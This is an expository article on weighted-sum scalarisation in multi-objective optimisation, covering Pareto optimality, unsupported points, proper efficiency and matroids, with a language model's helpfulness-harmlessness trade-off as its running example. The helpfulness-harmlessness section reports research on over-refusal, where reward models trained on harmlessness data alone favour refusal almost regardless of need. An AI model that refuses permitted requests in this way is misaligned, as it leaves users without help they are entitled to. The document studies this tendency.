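# Scalarisation of multiple objectives: when a weighted sum finds the best trade-off

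## Several objectives and one choice

Scalarisation turns several objectives into one number so that an ordinary optimiser can choose between options. An objective is any quantity that someone wants to make as large as possible, such as the stiffness of a beam or the accuracy of a forecast. Scalarisation is part of multi-objective optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics used in engineering, economics and machine learning. Its most common form is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's score by a fixed non-negative weight and adds the results. A weighted sum is easy to compute and explain, but maximising it finds the best trade-off only in some cases.

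Scalarisation is needed wherever getting more of one good thing means getting less of another. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives the example of a bridge, which should be light, rigid and stable against failure. In topology optimisation, software decides where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. De Weer et al. find that most published trade-off curves in the field come from either maximising a weighted sum or optimising a single objective while holding the others to set limits.

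Software needs a device like this because lists of scores have no natural order from worst to best. Any two single numbers can be ranked, but if one bridge is lighter and another is more rigid, neither bridge's list of scores is higher overall. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order, and *Multi-objective Optimization*, an online textbook appendix, gives this as the reason most problems with several objectives have no single optimal solution.

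### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For example, a language model can have two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines helpfulness as how much a response advances what the user is trying to do. A correct answer can still be unhelpful if it is incomplete, too long or based on a misreading of the question. Harmlessness is how well the response avoids damage from, for instance, dangerous advice, toxic content or the exposure of private information.

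Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as working criteria for a well-behaved assistant. They expected helpfulness to the user to conflict with harmlessness to others whenever a user asks for help with a harmful activity. They describe a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task "as long as this isn't harmful", so their definition of helpfulness already includes some harmlessness. Scoring the two separately requires dropping that proviso and measuring helpfulness by what the user gets, regardless of what the user then does with it.

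Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked a model for ordinary help and picked the better of two responses. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A scoring model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse on the other kind than the 50% expected by chance, so it was systematically favouring the responses that the other group judged worse. This is probably due in part to how the team collected the data, because when every conversation is an attempt to extract something harmful, the more obliging response is usually the worse one.

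More recent evidence points the same way. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, which score responses, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On a set of test prompts that called for refusal, the models trained only on harmlessness data preferred the refusal about 99% of the time. On a companion set that called for an answer, they preferred the answer only about 6% of the time, so they favoured refusal almost regardless of whether it was right. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, though, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models trained on a mixture of the data were better at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness at once. It is less clear how sharp the conflict is in current systems.

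The conflict also arises in only a minority of requests. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes the vast majority of interactions as everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, that involve no fundamental conflict. Anthropic also rejects the idea that an unhelpful response is automatically safe. One of its examples is a person who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer could help someone make a poisonous compound, but it also prevents accidents.

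Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, work through a harder request. A user wants precise electrical values for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. A fireworks technician might need them, and so might someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model supplied the numbers, but when the same request came in blunter wording it refused outright. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to look for safe ways of helping, withheld the numbers, pointed to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. So a model facing such a request has at least three courses open to it. Suppose that it has exactly three, with the following scores out of ten, helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

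- A, full compliance: (10, 0)
- B, partial help: (4, 4)
- C, refusal: (0, 10)

The scores are illustrative and deliberately stark. Yuan and colleagues would give a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives some credit for helpfulness, but C is a bare "no". The GPT-5 response would probably deserve more than 4 for harmlessness. B's scores are modest because it is a clumsier compromise that gives the user less than they wanted and still gives a malicious user some help.

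### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

The three responses are the options. The achievable set is the set of all lists of scores that some available option attains. Here it has just three points, (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). For a bridge it would usually have infinitely many, since a designer can vary each beam by any small amount.

One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every objective and better in at least one. An option is Pareto optimal when no available option dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of scores of the Pareto optimal options. De Weer and colleagues call Pareto optimal options "efficient" and their scores "nondominated". They define the same ideas with the inequalities reversed, because they minimise their objectives.

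All three responses are Pareto optimal because, in each pair, one is more helpful and the other is more harmless. A is more helpful than B (10 against 4) but less harmless (0 against 4). B is more helpful than C (4 against 0) but less harmless (4 against 10). A is ten points more helpful than C and ten points less harmless.

An option can be Pareto optimal without being a sensible compromise. If B scored (1, 1) instead of (4, 4), it would still be Pareto optimal, because A would still be less harmless than B and C would still be less helpful. Pareto optimality only means that no other option is better in some respect and worse in none.

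The theory often uses a looser notion, in which an option is weakly Pareto optimal when no other option is strictly better in every objective. A fourth response D, a refusal with a gratuitous insult in it, might score (0, 7). C dominates D, since the two are equally unhelpful and C is more harmless. But no response is strictly better than D in both objectives, because A and B are less harmless and C is only equally helpful. D is therefore weakly Pareto optimal but not Pareto optimal. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) gives the definition for maximisation and notes that every Pareto optimal option is also weakly Pareto optimal. The distinction matters because some methods guarantee only a weakly Pareto optimal option, which could be one like D that nobody would choose over C.

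Objectives conflict when no single option is best in all of them. If the user had asked how to boil an egg, a full answer might score (10, 10). It would dominate any response with a lower score, so the frontier would be a single point, with nothing to trade off. Where objectives do conflict, the frontier need not be a smooth curve. The frontier of the three responses is three isolated points, and in their structural design problems De Weer and colleagues found frontiers that bend inwards and frontiers that break into separate pieces.

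### Adding up the scores

Dominance leaves A, B and C all standing, and the model can send only one response. A weighted sum settles the matter by giving each response a total. With two objectives and weights that add up to one, the total is

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness,

where w is the weight on helpfulness. Making the weights add up to one loses nothing. Weights of 3 and 7 pick the same response as weights of 0.3 and 0.7, since every total is simply ten times larger, and *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) adopts the same convention on the ground that only the proportions between weights matter. Those proportions act as an exchange rate. When w is 0.7, one point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of harmlessness.

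| Weight on helpfulness | Total for A (10, 0) | Total for B (4, 4) | Total for C (0, 10) | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | C |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A and C tie |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | A |

No weight w makes B win. B comes second at 0.3 and 0.7 and last at 0.5, although equal weights might be expected to favour a response with equal scores. Because its two scores are equal, B's total is 4 whatever w is. A's total is 10w and C's is 10(1 − w), and the larger of those is never below 5. As w rises from 0 to 1, the choice switches directly from C to A, with a tie between them at 0.5. This happens because the achievable set is not convex, meaning that its boundary has a dent.

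The result also depends on how the graders spaced their marks, whereas dominance does not. Taking the square root of every score turns A into roughly (3.16, 0), B into (2, 2) and C into (0, 3.16). The order of the scores is unchanged, so all three responses remain Pareto optimal. At equal weights, however, B now wins with a total of 2, against about 1.58 for A and C. Anyone who adds up scores assumes that the step from 0 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 8. Real grading scales do not always support this assumption. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, evaluate helpfulness on an ordinal scale from 1 to 4, which fixes the order of the grades but not the distances between them.

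Two sample requests in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) show how changing the weights on the objectives can affect a trained model's responses. Asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model simply refused under weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness. Under equal weights it still declined, but offered to write a romantic scene focused on character and atmosphere. On a benign request for personal advice, both settings produced useful answers that differed mainly in tone. Two hand-picked samples are weak evidence, but like the egg example, they suggest that the weights matter most where the objectives conflict.

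### What "finds the best trade-off" could mean

The claim that a weighted sum finds the best trade-off runs together three questions which have different answers.

The option that a weighted sum selects is Pareto optimal if every weight is above zero, according to a standard theorem that De Weer and colleagues restate. If any weight is zero, the theorem guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. A and C are both Pareto optimal, as expected. But Pareto optimality takes little to achieve, so it is not a strong reason to choose an option.

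Some problems have Pareto optimal points that no choice of weights will find, and B is one of them. This matters most to people who use weights to explore. An engineer may run the same optimisation many times with different weights, plot the results as a picture of the frontier, and only then choose a design. De Weer and colleagues treat the ability to recover the whole frontier in this way as a crucial property of a scalarisation. Somebody who swept w from 0 to 1 over the three responses would see only A and C, and might wrongly conclude that partial help was impossible or that another response dominated it.

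No theorem about the achievable set can establish whether the point obtained is the one the chooser prefers, because that depends on what a person or organisation wants. A company that regards both detailed instructions and a bare refusal as unacceptable would prefer B, but no weights will select B. A more cautious company might prefer C and get it by setting w at 0.3, so the unreachability of B would not matter to it. If the same company set w at 0.7, perhaps because it had misjudged how its two grading scales compare, it would get A, which is Pareto optimal but is the response the company likes least. Whether a weighted sum finds the preferred point therefore depends heavily on where the weights come from and on whether the chooser's preferences have the form of a weighted sum.

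## What a weighted sum guarantees and what it misses

Any option that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal. To prove this, suppose that option x has the highest total and that another option y dominates it. Then y scores at least as high as x in every objective and higher in at least one. Because the weights are positive, y must also have a higher total than x, which contradicts the assumption that x has the highest. The proof holds for an achievable set of any shape, including one with dents or gaps.

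The argument can fail when a weight is zero, because if y beats x only in an objective with no weight, their totals are equal. Suppose the model in the earlier example could also send the full instructions with a safety warning, for a score of (10, 1). This response dominates A, which scores (10, 0). But with all the weight on helpfulness, both responses total 10, and an optimiser might return either.

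When some weights are zero, an option x with the highest total is still weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is strictly better in every objective. Such an option would also be better in the objectives with positive weights, so its total would be higher. If x is the only option with the highest total, it is fully Pareto optimal, because any option that dominated it would have to tie with it. Replacing the zero weights with very small positive ones guarantees full Pareto optimality even when there are ties.

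### When every trade-off has its weights

The converse needs a further condition, because B is Pareto optimal but no weights select it. Every Pareto optimal point maximises some weighted sum if the downward closure is convex. The downward closure is the achievable set together with every point that is no better in any objective than some achievable point. On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, it adds everything below and to the left of the achievable points. These extra points leave the Pareto frontier unchanged, but they fill in any dents on the side of the set away from the frontier, which don't affect the choice.

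The proof is geometric. Take a Pareto optimal point p and draw the region of points that are strictly better than p in both objectives, which is the open quadrant above and to the right of p. The downward closure cannot overlap this quadrant, because then some achievable point would dominate p. Both regions are convex, and the separating hyperplane theorem states that a straight line can always pass between two convex regions that do not overlap. (With more than two objectives, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane.)

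This line has to go through p, since p belongs to the downward closure and the quadrant comes arbitrarily close to it. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. So it slopes downwards, or is horizontal or vertical, and its equation has the form

w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × harmlessness = constant,

where neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. Every achievable point lies on the line or on the side with lower totals, so p has the highest total for these weights.

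The same proof works if p is only weakly Pareto optimal. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, restate the standard result for this case. When the downward closure is convex, the weakly Pareto optimal points are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum, with zero weights allowed.

They also give a condition that is often easier to check. The downward closure is convex if the options form a convex set and every objective is concave. The options form a convex set when any blend of two options is itself an option, as with two ways of dividing a budget. An objective is concave when a blend scores at least as well as the corresponding average of the two original scores, as happens with constant or diminishing returns. Under these conditions, the average of any two achievable points lies at or below the scores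 of some option, so it belongs to the downward closure.

### Weights as an exchange rate

Suppose a team has 100 hours to spend on improving a model's answers to risky requests. It spends t hours on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness. The split that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores depends on how the scores change with the hours spent.

With diminishing returns, the helpfulness score might be √t and the harmlessness score √(100 − t). The first 25 hours on helpfulness add 5 points, and the remaining 75 add only 5 more. The squares of the two scores add up to 100, so the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 10. The arc's downward closure is convex, although the arc itself is not, because a straight line between two of its points leaves the arc.

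Weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness select the point at about (8.3, 5.5), where the team spends roughly 69 hours on helpfulness. With these weights, the total rises when the loss in harmlessness is less than 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times the gain in helpfulness. At (6, 8), a small gain in helpfulness lowers harmlessness by only 0.75 times as much, so moving hours towards helpfulness raises the total. The ratio reaches 1.5 at about (8.3, 5.5), and moving further lowers the total. On a smooth frontier that bulges outwards, choosing weights amounts to choosing a slope, and the optimiser finds the point where the frontier has that slope.

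With constant returns, each hour adds a tenth of a point to whichever objective the team spends it on. The frontier is the straight line on which the two scores add up to 10. Equal weights give every point on this line a weighted sum of 5, so the choice among them depends on chance or on details of the software. Any other weights put all 100 hours into the objective with the larger weight. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore moves the choice from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

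Increasing returns make the frontier bend inwards. Suppose helpfulness is t²/1,000 and harmlessness is (100 − t)²/1,000, perhaps because each kind of work needs a long build-up before it produces results. An even split now scores only (2.5, 2.5). The highest weighted sum is at one of the two ends of the frontier, whatever the weights.

| Weight on helpfulness | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
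|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (2.4, 9.7) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| 0.4 | (5.5, 8.3) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| 0.5 | (7.1, 7.1) | All points tie | (0, 10) and (10, 0) tie |
| 0.6 | (8.3, 5.5) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 0.8 | (9.7, 2.4) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

On the inward-bending frontier, following the rule about slopes leads to the worst split instead of the best. With equal weights, the slope matches at (2.5, 2.5), where the total is 2.5, the lowest on the frontier, compared with 5 at either end.

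### Even weights give uneven points

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) describes sweeping the weights to map the frontier as a standard technique. Even when the frontier bulges outwards and a weighted sum can reach every point on it, evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced points. This is because the weights determine the slope of the frontier at the point found, and that slope can stay almost constant over a long stretch and then change sharply.

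On the quarter circle, evenly spaced weights select points that are only slightly closer together near the ends of the arc. Moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.4 shifts the selected point by about 11 degrees, while moving it from 0.1 to 0 shifts it by about 6 degrees.

It gets much worse when the frontier is nearly straight. Suppose that returns diminish only a little, so that the frontier satisfies

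helpfulness^1.1 + harmlessness^1.1 = 10^1.1.

A weight of 0.5 selects about (5.3, 5.3), but a weight of 0.4 selects about (0.2, 9.9), and 0.6 selects about (9.9, 0.2). Of the eleven points in a sweep in steps of 0.1, ten would be in or very near the corners. To get a point like (2.6, 7.9), the engineer would need a weight of about 0.473. An even spread of points therefore requires very unevenly spaced weights. To choose those weights, the engineer would have to know the shape of the frontier, which is what they were running the sweep to learn.

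### The ends of the frontier

No strictly positive weights select the two ends of the quarter circle, although both are Pareto optimal. The frontier is vertical at (10, 0), so giving harmlessness a weight of just 0.01 moves the choice to about (9.9995, 0.1). Smaller weights move the choice closer to (10, 0), but only a weight of zero on harmlessness selects it.

There is also a practical reason to be wary of that point. Moving from (10, 0) to a harmlessness score of 1 lowers helpfulness by about 0.05 points, so the gain is roughly 20 times the loss. For a smaller move, to a harmlessness score of 0.1, the gain is about 200 times the loss, and this ratio grows without limit as the move shrinks. Few people who cared about harmlessness at all would stay at (10, 0) when they could gain some by giving up so little helpfulness.

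In 1968 Geoffrion proposed a stricter standard, proper efficiency, that rules such points out. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025) set out his definition in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*. A Pareto optimal option is properly efficient if there is a fixed number M such that whenever another option is better in one objective, it is worse in some other objective, and the gain is at most M times that loss.

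Maximising a weighted sum with strictly positive weights always gives a properly efficient option. With two objectives, the ratio of the weights limits the trade-offs that alternatives can offer. If weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness select an option, no alternative can offer more than 1.5 points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness given up, because such an alternative would have had a higher total. When the downward closure is convex, strictly positive weights also reach every properly efficient option. So on an outward-bulging frontier, allowing zero weights adds at most a few options, near which alternatives offer arbitrarily large gains in one objective for each point given up in another.

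This complication does not arise in linear programs, where the objectives and constraints are all linear, as in a factory that mixes ingredients in fixed proportions. Isermann proved in 1974 that every Pareto optimal solution of a linear program maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. The frontier has finitely many flat pieces, so its slope cannot gradually approach the vertical as it does at the end of a circle. In the constant-returns example, where the frontier is a straight line, (10, 0) maximises the weighted sum for every helpfulness weight above 0.5.

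### Quadratic objectives

The downward closure is convex if the objectives are concave on a convex set, but it can also be convex when they are not. *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization* (Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yıldırım, 2026) studies quadratic objectives, which contain squares and products of the decision variables. For example, the variance of an investment portfolio is quadratic, and radiation therapy planners use quadratic functions of the dose.

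With exactly two quadratic objectives and no constraints, the downward closure is always convex, even if neither objective is concave. The same is true when the only constraints are linear equations, such as requiring a portfolio's shares to add up to one. In both cases, weighted sums can find every weakly Pareto optimal option if zero weights are allowed, and every properly efficient option with positive weights alone.

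One of their examples, rewritten for maximisation, has the objectives y² − 2x² and x² − 2y². Neither has a maximum by itself, since the first grows without limit as y increases and the second as x increases. With equal weights, however, the weighted sum is −½(x² + y²), which is highest when both variables are zero. If the weight on the first objective is below one third or above two thirds, the sum has no upper limit. The convexity result therefore does not mean that every weighted sum has a maximum. Eichfelder and colleagues show that some problems with a convex downward closure have no weakly Pareto optimal options at all, because it is always possible to improve every objective at once.

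The result can also fail when the constraints include linear inequalities, such as a ban on negative holdings in a portfolio, or when there are three or more objectives. Eichfelder and colleagues give a case with three unconstrained quadratic objectives in which setting both variables to zero is weakly Pareto optimal, yet no weighted sum has a maximum. In each objective, once rewritten for maximisation, the coefficients of the two squared variables add up to 1. The same is true of any weighted average of the three, so the average must grow without limit in at least one direction.

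### Points that no weights select

For any weight w on helpfulness, B totals 4 and A or C totals at least 5, so B maximises no weighted sum. A Pareto optimal point like this is called unsupported. A and C are supported, since each maximises some weighted sum.

B lies below the straight line from A to C. The midpoint of that line is (5, 5), which is better than B in both objectives. No single response scores (5, 5), but choosing between A and C by coin toss would achieve it on average. In Neussel and Stein's general version of this test, a point is unsupported, even with zero weights allowed, exactly when some weighted average of other Pareto optimal points is strictly better than it in every objective. The test requires every dominated point to be dominated by a Pareto optimal point, which is always true when there are finitely many options.

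If B scored (6, 6) instead, its total would be 6 for all weights. It would beat A when the helpfulness weight w was below 0.6 and beat C when w was above 0.4, so it would win between those two values. If B scored (5, 5), it would lie on the line between A and C and would be supported only at w = 0.5, where all three responses tie.

The case of (6, 6) also shows that a weighted sum can find every Pareto optimal point even when the downward closure is not convex. The downward closure of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) has a boundary like a staircase, but all three points are supported. A weighted sum misses a Pareto optimal point only if that point falls below the lines or planes that join the others.

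Bachtler (2026) proves that the weights that select a given point form a convex set. The proof appears in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, a collection of proofs for results that specialists tend to take for granted. With two objectives, the set is a single interval, such as the one from 0.4 to 0.6. Bachtler also distinguishes the extreme supported points, which are the corners of the outline that joins the supported points. B is extreme at (6, 6), but at (5, 5) it would be supported without being extreme. Under mild conditions, every set of weights has a maximiser among the extreme points. An optimiser that returns one winner for each set of weights may therefore never return the supported points between the corners, even though they tie with the corners at the right weights.

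### Discrete problems

Unsupported points are most common when the options are discrete. A standard example is the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fit into a bag of limited capacity. The objectives can be linear, with each item adding a fixed amount to each score, but Isermann's theorem does not apply because nobody can pack half an item. If the bag holds a single item and the items score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the problem is the same as the choice between A, B and C. If items could be split, half of the first and half of the last would score (5, 5).

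Könen and Stiglmayr report that in discrete problems of this kind the unsupported points typically outnumber the supported ones and are often harder to compute. Unsupported points also occur in some problems with a lot of structure, such as choosing among the bases of a matroid. Sweeping the weights can therefore miss most of the frontier without any sign that points are missing.

Könen and Stiglmayr found several definitions of "supported" points in the literature, sometimes within a single publication, and showed that these can give different sets of points. They propose calling a Pareto optimal solution supported if it maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights, and weakly supported if it maximises one in which some weights may be zero, so every supported solution is also weakly supported.

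The distinction matters in discrete problems with three or more objectives. Suppose A, B and C each also score 9 for brevity. With all the weight on brevity they tie, so B now maximises a weighted sum and counts as weakly supported. B is no easier to select than before, because any positive weights on all three objectives still favour A or C. Könen and Stiglmayr's example works the same way, with four options that tie on a third objective. In a finite problem with only two objectives, the two notions coincide. If no pair of positive weights makes B the best response, putting all the weight on one objective won't either.

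The definition also affects how hard the points are to compute. In the minimum-cost flow problem, which asks for the cheapest way to send goods through a network, an algorithm can list the supported solutions in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the length of the list. According to Könen and Stiglmayr, no algorithm can do the same for the weakly supported solutions unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If every option ties on one objective, all Pareto optimal options are weakly supported, so listing them can be as hard as listing the whole frontier.

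Missing most of the points matters less if the remaining ones are spread well across the frontier. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested this on knapsack problems and on assignment problems, which match people to tasks. She generated the data in several ways and used several measures of quality. The supported points "almost always" represented the whole frontier well, even though the unsupported points outnumbered them.

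Later work supports this finding but narrows it. *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Network Problems by Supported Non-dominated Points* (Könen, Löhken and Stiglmayr, 2026) examines networks in which each link has a limited capacity. The full set of supported points consistently represented the frontier well. The extreme supported points (the corners) did worse on their own as capacities grew, probably because larger capacities allow many more solutions between neighbouring corners. A simple sweep of the weights may return only the corners, so it may represent the frontier less well when capacities are large.

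Könen and colleagues also considered a decision-maker who wants to see only a small, fixed number of alternatives. Choosing them from the supported points gave nearly the same quality as choosing them from the complete frontier, without the extra computation needed to find the unsupported points. These results concern how well a set of points covers a frontier, mostly in problems with many solutions, where someone who wants an unsupported point can probably find a supported one nearby. But when A, B and C are the only options, leaving out B removes the only compromise.

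## Matroids and the greedy algorithm

Unsupported points can occur even when a problem is highly structured and the optimiser is exact. Matroids have so much structure that the greedy algorithm, a very simple procedure, maximises any weighted sum exactly, but many of them still have Pareto optimal points that no weights select.

### What a matroid is

A matroid consists of a finite set of elements and a family of allowed subsets. Bachtler, Fritz and Ruzika (2026), in *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points*, state the three conditions that the allowed subsets must meet:

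- The empty set is allowed.
- Every subset of an allowed set is allowed.
- If one allowed set is smaller than another, then adding some element of the larger set to the smaller one gives another allowed set.

The third condition is the exchange property. An allowed set that cannot grow is called a basis. All bases have the same number of elements, which is the rank of the matroid.

Ehrgott (1995) works with three classes of matroid in *On Matroids with Multiple Objectives*. In a uniform matroid, a set is allowed if it has at most k elements, so a basis is any choice of exactly k, such as two proposals out of four. The exchange property holds because any other element can be added to a set with fewer than k elements.

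In a partition matroid, the elements fall into groups, and an allowed set has at most one element from each group. If a language model has several candidate responses to each of 100 requests, a basis contains one response to each request. The larger of two allowed sets always has an element from a group that the smaller set doesn't use, so the exchange property holds.

In a graphic matroid, the elements are the possible links of a network, and a set of links is allowed if it contains no loop. If the network is connected, the bases are its spanning trees, which connect every site with the fewest possible links. A loop-free set of links divides the sites into connected clusters, and each extra link reduces the number of clusters by one. A larger loop-free set therefore has fewer clusters than a smaller one, so at least one of its links must join two of the smaller set's clusters. Adding that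 link to the smaller set creates no loop, so the exchange property holds.

### The greedy algorithm

Suppose that each element has a value and that a set is worth the sum of the values of its elements. The greedy algorithm looks for the basis with the highest total:

1. Sort the elements from the highest value to the lowest, breaking ties in any way.
2. Start with the empty set.
3. Go through the elements in order. Add each one if the resulting set is allowed, and otherwise discard it for good.

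The greedy algorithm sorts the elements once, then checks each one once. On a spanning-tree problem, this is Kruskal's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the best remaining link that does not close a loop.

Greedy never reconsiders a choice, so it is not obvious that it finds the best basis. The proof below is close to the one in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (Edmonds, 1971). Let g₁, g₂, …, gᵣ be the elements that greedy chooses, in order, and suppose that some other basis has a higher total. Let h₁, h₂, …, hᵣ be the elements of that basis, from highest value to lowest. Since its total is higher, hₖ must be worth more than gₖ at some position k.

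The sets {g₁, …, gₖ₋₁} and {h₁, …, hₖ} are both allowed and the second is larger, so by the exchange property some hᵢ that is not in the first set can be added to it to give another allowed set. This hᵢ is worth at least as much as hₖ, and so more than gₖ. Greedy must therefore have considered hᵢ before gₖ, when it had chosen at most g₁, …, gₖ₋₁. Adding hᵢ was allowed then, because subsets of allowed sets are allowed, so greedy would have added it. This contradicts the fact that hᵢ is not among g₁, …, gₖ₋₁.

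The argument proves a stronger result than the theorem. If the elements of each basis are ranked from most to least valuable, the element at each rank in the greedy basis is at least as valuable as the element at the same rank in any other basis.

### Why greedy needs a matroid

Suppose that the elements a, b and c have values 3, 2 and 2, and that the allowed sets are {a}, {b, c} and their subsets. The greedy algorithm picks a, cannot add b or c, and stops with a total of 3. The best choice is {b, c}, with a total of 4. The allowed sets do not form a matroid, because {a} is smaller than {b, c} but neither b nor c can be added to it. Such families are common in practice. For example, a budget of 2 permits exactly these sets if a costs 2 and b and c cost 1 each.

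Greedy would succeed on this family if a were worth 5, because taking a would then be the best choice. But for any family that is closed under removing elements and is not a matroid, some values make greedy fail. Such a family must contain an allowed set I, with k elements, and a larger allowed set J such that adding any further element of J to I gives a set that is not allowed. Give each element of I a value slightly above 1, each remaining element of J a value of 1, and everything else a value of 0. Greedy takes all of I and then nothing else of any value, so its total is slightly above k, while J is worth at least k + 1.

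Together, the two halves form the Rado–Edmonds theorem. For a family of sets closed under removing elements, the greedy algorithm finds the highest total for every assignment of values if and only if the family is a matroid. Edmonds showed that if the family is not a matroid, the algorithm can fail even when every value is 0 or 1, provided ties may be broken unfavourably.

### Weighted sums over a matroid

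With two objectives, each element has two scores. If a set's scores are the sums of its elements' scores, then the set's weighted sum is the sum of its elements' weighted sums. So for any weights, running the greedy algorithm once, with each element's weighted sum as its value, finds a set with the best weighted sum.

Some objectives that are not sums can be rewritten as sums. *Computation in Multicriteria Matroid Optimization* (De Loera, Haws and colleagues) describes a planner who chooses a spanning tree by installation cost, monthly running cost and reliability. Both costs are sums over the links. If links fail independently, the probability that they all work is a product, but its logarithm is a sum.

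Suppose that a team can make two of four possible changes to a model, and that the gains add up. The changes have the following scores, helpfulness first:

- p: (9, 1)
- q: (6, 5)
- r: (5, 6)
- s: (1, 9)

This is a uniform matroid of rank 2, so greedy takes the two changes with the highest weighted scores.

| Weight on helpfulness | Changes from highest to lowest value | Greedy's choice | Scores |
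|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4/7 | p, q, r, s | pq | (15, 6) |
| 5/9 to 4/7 | q, p, r, s | pq | (15, 6) |
| 1/2 to 5/9 | q, r, p, s | qr | (11, 11) |
| 4/9 to 1/2 | r, q, s, p | qr | (11, 11) |
| 3/7 to 4/9 | r, s, q, p | rs | (6, 15) |
| Below 3/7 | s, r, q, p | rs | (6, 15) |

The selection switches only at weights of 5/9 and 4/9. At the other boundaries in the table, the two changes that swap positions in the ranking are either both chosen or both left out.

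Of the three other pairs, ps scores (10, 10) and qr dominates it. The other two, pr at (14, 7) and qs at (7, 14), are Pareto optimal, but greedy never returns either of them. To choose pr, it would have to rank both p and r above q. But p beats q only when the weight on helpfulness is above 4/7, and r beats q only when that weight is below 1/2. By symmetry, greedy can't choose qs either. A better optimiser wouldn't find these pairs, because greedy already finds the highest weighted sum every time.

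This may seem to conflict with Isermann's theorem that every Pareto optimal solution of a linear program maximises a weighted sum, because Edmonds showed that finding the best allowed set in a matroid amounts to solving a linear program. Each element has a variable that is 1 if the element is chosen and 0 if it is not. No variable may be negative, and the variables for any group of elements may add up to at most the size of the largest allowed set within that group. The corners of the region that these inequalities describe are exactly the allowed sets.

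As with the knapsack, the theorem does not apply when each change must be made in full or not at all. If the team could make part of a change, taking all of q, three quarters of p and one quarter of r would score (14, 7.25), which dominates pr.

Choosing one of the responses A, B and C is also a matroid problem, since it means picking one element out of three. The greedy algorithm takes the response with the highest weighted score, which is never B. With two such requests, each needing a response, the candidates form a partition matroid, and the algorithm chooses a response to each request separately. Partial help on both requests totals (8, 8), which is worse than full compliance with one and refusal of the other, at (10, 10). Full compliance with one and partial help on the other totals (14, 4), which is Pareto optimal but does not maximise the weighted sum for any weights.

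Outside matroids, using the greedy algorithm to maximise a weighted sum may not even give a Pareto-optimal option. In the family of {a}, {b, c} and their subsets, suppose element a scores (3, 3) and elements b and c score (2, 2) each. The greedy algorithm returns {a} for all weights, although {b, c} scores (4, 4) and dominates it. The guarantee of Pareto optimality covers options that maximise the weighted sum, and {a} does not.

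### Moving between supported bases

In the example, going from pq to qr means replacing p with r, and going from qr to rs means replacing q with s. Ehrgott proved that, for every matroid with two objectives, any supported basis can be turned into any other by exchanging one element at a time so that every basis along the way is also supported.

Bachtler and colleagues give a short proof using a stronger exchange property that Brualdi published in 1969. For any bases B and B′ and any element e of B, there is an element e′ of B′ such that swapping e and e′ leaves both sets as bases. Suppose that B and B′ both have the highest total for some weights, and choose an element e of B that is not in B′. If e and e′ had different values, the swap would raise the total of one of the bases, which is impossible because both totals are already the highest. Replacing e′ with e in B′ therefore gives a basis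 that still has the highest total and has one more element in common with B. Repeating this turns B′ into B. At the weights where the choice changes, the old and new bases tie, so these chains of swaps connect the chosen bases across the whole range of weights.

Single exchanges are also enough to maximise one weighted sum. De Loera and colleagues use the fact that if a search starts from any basis and keeps making exchanges that raise the total, it can stop only at the highest total. However, Ehrgott notes that the full set of Pareto optimal bases need not be connected, so a search that moves through it one exchange at a time may miss some unsupported bases.

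A search also cannot always step directly from one extreme supported point (a corner of the frontier's outline) to the next. Suppose the task is to choose two of four elements, two scoring (1, 0) and two scoring (0, 1). The only corners are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their bases have no element in common. Any path between them passes through a mixed pair, which scores (1, 1) and maximises the weighted sum only at equal weights, where it ties with both corners. Bachtler and colleagues found the same pattern in a small spanning-tree problem.

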